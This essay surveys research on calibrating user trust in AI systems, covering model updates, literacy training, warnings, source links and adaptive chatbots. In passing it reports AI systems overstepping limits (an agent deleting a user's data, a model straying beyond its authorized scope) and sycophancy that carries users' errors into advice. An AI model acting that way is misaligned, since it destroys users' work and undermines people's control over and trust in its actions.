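What a user has learned about a system can stop being true when the developer updates it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who uses a program that predicts, with 95 percent accuracy, which patients will have to return to the hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98 percent accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients. As a result, the doctor may now make the wrong decisions for some of the patients she was most confident about.

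To test this, the researchers hired online workers to play a game in which an AI assistant called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. For each of 150 objects, a player could either accept Marvin's answer or get a perfect answer that earned nothing. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

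After 75 objects, some players got a version of Marvin that was right 85 percent of the time. If the new version made no new kinds of error, for example by failing only on small blue squares, they did better than players who got no update. If it made new kinds of error, they did worse than players who kept the less accurate version.

The payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose blue squares make up 20 of every 100 objects and account for all of Marvin's errors. A player who has learned this accepts the other 80 answers and earns $3.20. Now suppose the new version makes 15 errors per 100 objects, none of them on blue squares. If she keeps her old rule, she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so she gains $2.60, loses $2.40 and ends with 20 cents.

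These players saw the result of every choice, so they could eventually learn the new pattern. A lawyer who rarely finds out which of her citations were wrong would take much longer.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A compatibility score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. The researchers trained simple programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in the hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved every program's predictions, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version fails on 60 percent of the cases that the old one got right. Developers can raise the score by penalizing new errors during training. In these tests, a moderate penalty reduced accuracy only slightly,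 while a strong one could reduce it a lot.

Language models are very different from these programs, but their updates can also introduce new errors. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 produced false case citations about five times as often as the best version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope. Users who had correctly learned to trust the older model in either respect would have had to adjust their expectations. Release notes could help if they listed what a new version does worse, although many users would never read them.

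### Does understanding the system help?

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) found signs that explaining how an AI system works can make people less likely to catch its errors. The opposite would be expected if people trusted the system too much because they didn't understand it. They gave 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with an assistant that offered five suggestions at a time. The researchers had put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of the five. Beforehand, half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked.

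People learned from the longer video. For example, 79 percent of those who watched it knew that the software filters the model's suggestions before displaying them, compared with 21 percent of the other group. But on average, 22.6 percent of the suggestions accepted by those who watched the longer video contained a planted mistake, compared with 14.6 percent in the other group. Their finished letters also had more mistakes, and they rated the assistant as easier to use.

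Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent, which led people to trust it too much. The details of the explanation may also have contributed, since someone who learns that the software filters its suggestions could reasonably expect it to have removed the bad ones. The explanation covered how the assistant produced suggestions but not which mistakes to look for.

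The evidence that the explanation did harm is weak. The difference between 22.6 and 14.6 percent was not statistically significant (p = 0.084), although the number of faulty suggestions accepted per word did differ significantly (p = 0.015). More of the people who saw the short video were native English speakers (67 percent versus 42 percent), which may have helped them spot mistakes. Neither difference was significant once the researchers controlled for native language. In a pilot study with eight people, the difference was in the opposite direction. Still, people who understood the assistant better did not appear to catch more of its errors in the main experiment.

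*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a similarly disappointing result. Some high school seniors were randomly assigned to read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. The students then solved math puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They followed the wrong recommendations 52.1 percent of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, the text did make students ignore more of the correct recommendations.

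Practice may work better than explanation alone. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students learned how chatbots work and fail, then practiced judging answers and improving the questions they asked. Two days later, 76 of these students and 40 who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information.

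| | Attended the workshop | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted an incomplete question** | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| **Accepted a complete question** | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| **Asked a follow-up after accepting an incomplete question** | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| **Average final score (out of 20)** | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group was clearly more selective only on the incomplete questions, which suggests that these students had not simply become more suspicious in general. But the school assigned whole classes to the workshop, and 27 students who attended it missed the test, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The test also didn't cover checking facts against outside sources, the skill the lawyer needs most.

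Students' reports beforehand of how much they knew about chatbots and trusted them were almost unrelated to their scores (a correlation of 0.01). A school would therefore learn little from a questionnaire about whether such a course worked. The course also takes two hours per student, much longer than reading a short text. But the habit of questioning an answer should be less likely to become outdated after an update than facts about a particular product.

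### Warnings and descriptions

Warning notices are cheap and can reach every user. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 16 percent of participants recommended clearer warnings about the uncertainty of AI. But general calls for caution may not help. Peters and Scharlau asked people to classify images with advice from an AI system whose quality the researchers lowered during the experiment. TRR 318, the German research group behind the study, reports that urging people to be skeptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

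One likely reason is that a general warning gives people no way to tell which answers to doubt. The line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears under right and wrong answers alike, and people may stop noticing it. More specific warnings sometimes work. In the Boston University experiment, the warning about summaries made students check more, but the warning about math had no significant effect.

In 2019, Kocielnik and colleagues tested several ways of preparing people for the mistakes of an AI assistant that detected meeting requests in emails. The assistant was only 50 percent accurate, but the preparation made people more willing to accept it. That is useful to the company that makes it, but someone can accept an imperfect assistant and still fail to notice the meetings it missed.

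Morabito and colleagues found that even false descriptions of a product's abilities change what people expect. Accurate descriptions could presumably have as much influence, if people can understand them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what a score of 85 percent on MMLU, a well-known benchmark, would mean to an everyday user. The paper proposes simpler reports on how a model is likely to behave, which could correct the conclusions people draw from a few answers. For example, the lawyer might read in such a report that a model explains famous doctrines well but often gets county zoning rules wrong. The developer would have to revise the report with every update to the model.

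A notice could also list common features that a product lacks. "This chatbot cannot open links" would have been relevant to 221 of the 450 WildChat conversations in which O'Brien and colleagues found a possible misconception. The notice is short, and users can act on it by pasting in the page's text. If a chatbot searches only some of the time, the notice would have to appear with the answer and state whether the chatbot had searched. Each extra notice also takes up some of the user's attention, as approval prompts do.

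### Showing the sources

Degachi and colleagues tested whether an interface could teach people how a chatbot works while they use it. Sixteen people who already used chatbots to search for information did four search tasks. The first version of the interface showed only the chatbot's answer. The second added links to its sources, the third added the search query, and the fourth added a "yes" or "no" for whether the answer was in the sources.

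Participants liked the links and often opened them, but most did not conclude from them that the chatbot had searched the web. The three who did already knew more about such systems than the others. Some participants had seen chatbots invent links or add them after writing an answer, so they weren't sure what the links meant. In two cases, seeing the query as well as the links made it clear that the chatbot had searched. Degachi and colleagues conclude that the extra information helped people interpret the system only if they already understood it fairly well.

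Average satisfaction fell from 5.00 out of 7 with the first version to 4.60, 3.38 and 4.33 with the other three. The researchers think people may have become more aware of the system's errors and limits, so lower satisfaction could be a sign of success. But everyone used the four versions in the same order, so fatigue might explain part of the decline, and averages from 16 people are imprecise. If transparency does make users less satisfied, companies will have a reason to avoid it.

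Links also require the user to open each page and find the relevant sentence, which an interface could avoid by showing the source passage beside the claim. Suppose this cut the lawyer's time to check a brief from three hours to 20 minutes, and the cost from $900 to $100. If filing an invented case would cost her $30,000 on average, checking would be worthwhile once the risk reached about 0.3 percent, instead of 3 percent. On the evening of a deadline, that threshold would fall from about 17 percent to about 2 percent, so a lawyer who puts the risk at 10 percent would check even then.

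The software should copy the passage directly from the document, because a model could introduce errors by rewriting it. But the design helps only if people act on what they read, and PaperTrail's display of evidence did not detectably change how much people relied on the model.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies of overreliance mostly used multiple-choice questions with one right answer. Their results may not apply to a legal brief, where a suggestion can be partly right.

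### Changing the system to fit the expectation

The remedies so far all require users to change. Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction*, instead adapted the system to its users. They had people ask a chatbot about the rules for business travel. The three chatbots in the study all used the same prewritten text, arranged as a tree of questions and answers. One went through the tree step by step, and another jumped straight to the text that best matched the question. The third adapted to how a person phrased the question. It asked follow-up questions when the question was vague and could answer immediately when it was precise.

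People began with contradictory expectations. Some planned to type keywords and others full sentences, and some expected a direct answer while others expected a long exchange. Among those who used the direct-answer chatbot, people who had expected a long exchange were less successful than the rest. The 2024 preprint, *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction*, gives these results for 63 people and 188 conversations:

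| | Step by step | Direct answer | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Successful conversations** | 44% | 57% | 77% |
| **Successful when the answer depended on details of the user's trip** | 23% | 25% | 58% |
| **Average number of turns** | 13.3 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| **Average trust (out of 5)** | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The adaptive chatbot suited more people without anyone having to explain it to them, but developers must first find out what users expect.

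This chatbot adapted only the form of the conversation, and it could not invent answers because people had written them all in advance. Adapting the content to a user's beliefs would be risky. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that when users' errors carried over into a chatbot's responses, both its advice and the users' final results got worse. Training people in AI literacy and prompting reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

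Developers can also train a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. Users would then be right to expect its answers to be usually correct. Gemini 4 Argon came close to this on AA-Omniscience, but it gave neither a fully correct nor a wrong answer to half of the questions. Many people dislike getting no answer. In the study by Degachi and colleagues, some participants were disappointed when the chatbot referred them to an expert without answering. One said that the chatbot "did a spectacular job in like not killing me", but that it had not completed the task.

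Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared how 480 people reacted to different kinds of refusal. The most popular was "partial compliance", where the model gives general information without the details. It reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But these refusals were about safety, and partial compliance would be a bad way to handle missing knowledge, because it is deliberately vague and never states that the model is refusing. A lawyer who asked about a case and got such a reply might take it for the whole answer. It would be better for the model to say that it found nothing and suggest where she could look.

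Developers can also make the product perform the check that users expect. If software looked up every case before the lawyer saw it, she would be right to assume that something had. Replit took a similar approach when it separated test databases from live ones after its agent deleted Lemkin's data. Such measures take engineering work and computing time, but they protect even users who ignore notices.

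Automatic citation checks can also create false expectations. They still miss errors, and a lawyer who sees the label "verified" may assume the software checked whether the case is still good law. If it checked only that the case exists, "This case exists" would be a more accurate label.

### Does trust follow reliability?

A remedy can lower people's trust without making it any more accurate. Jacovi and colleagues propose a test that can show the difference:

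1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how reliable it really is, for example by making it worse or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more participants' trust changes when the system changes, the more of that trust was warranted. To make the test realistic, participants should have to notice the change from the evidence they would have in ordinary use.

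In an invented example, researchers measure how often people rely on a chatbot's answers when 90 percent are right, and again after making the chatbot worse so that only 60 percent are right. They do this first without any remedy, then with a general warning, and finally with a remedy that makes reliance follow accuracy. The last two columns assume that people can't tell which answers are right.

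| | Reliance at 90% accuracy | Reliance at 60% accuracy | Right answers rejected, per 100 answers at 90% accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No remedy** | 80% | 78% | 18 | 31 |
| **General warning** | 50% | 48% | 45 | 19 |
| **Reliance follows accuracy** | 90% | 60% | 9 | 24 |

Without the warning, people's reliance on the chatbot falls by only 2 percentage points when its accuracy falls by 30, so hardly any of their trust is warranted. With the warning, they rely on it much less, but their reliance still falls by only 2 points when the chatbot gets worse, so they are more cautious but no better at noticing how reliable it is. Researchers who tested only the weaker chatbot would probably call the warning a success, because people accept 19 wrong answers instead of 31. But with the better chatbot, the warning makes them reject 45 right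 answers instead of 18. The text that Puppart and Aru tested may have had an even worse effect, since it led students to reject more correct advice without significantly reducing their use of wrong advice.

Reliance doesn't have to match accuracy exactly. If the lawyer needs to be 75 percent confident before she accepts an answer, and can't tell the good answers from the bad, she should accept everything from the better chatbot and nothing from the weaker one. If a mistake would be disastrous, she might be right to rely on neither. Knowing which answers are wrong would be even more useful to her, but the test doesn't measure that unless researchers also record which answers people accept.

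Jacovi and colleagues add that the task should take real effort and that a mistake should have consequences. Someone who already knows the answer doesn't depend on the system, so asking her whether she trusts it reveals little.

Few of these experiments come close to meeting the test. Bansal and colleagues changed Marvin's accuracy while players had money at stake, but they measured earnings instead of trust. Peters and Scharlau made their system worse, and calls for skepticism did not help people cope with it. Vanderlyn and colleagues ran a rough version of the test by comparing three chatbots that differed in how often people succeeded with them. Average trust was higher for the chatbots people succeeded with more often, but the differences were not statistically significant. They suggest that people who knew little about business travel may have struggled to tell whether an answer was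 correct. Rismani and colleagues and Clerc and colleagues did not deliberately vary their systems' reliability, so their results can't show whether people who had learned to question a weak system would trust a better one more.
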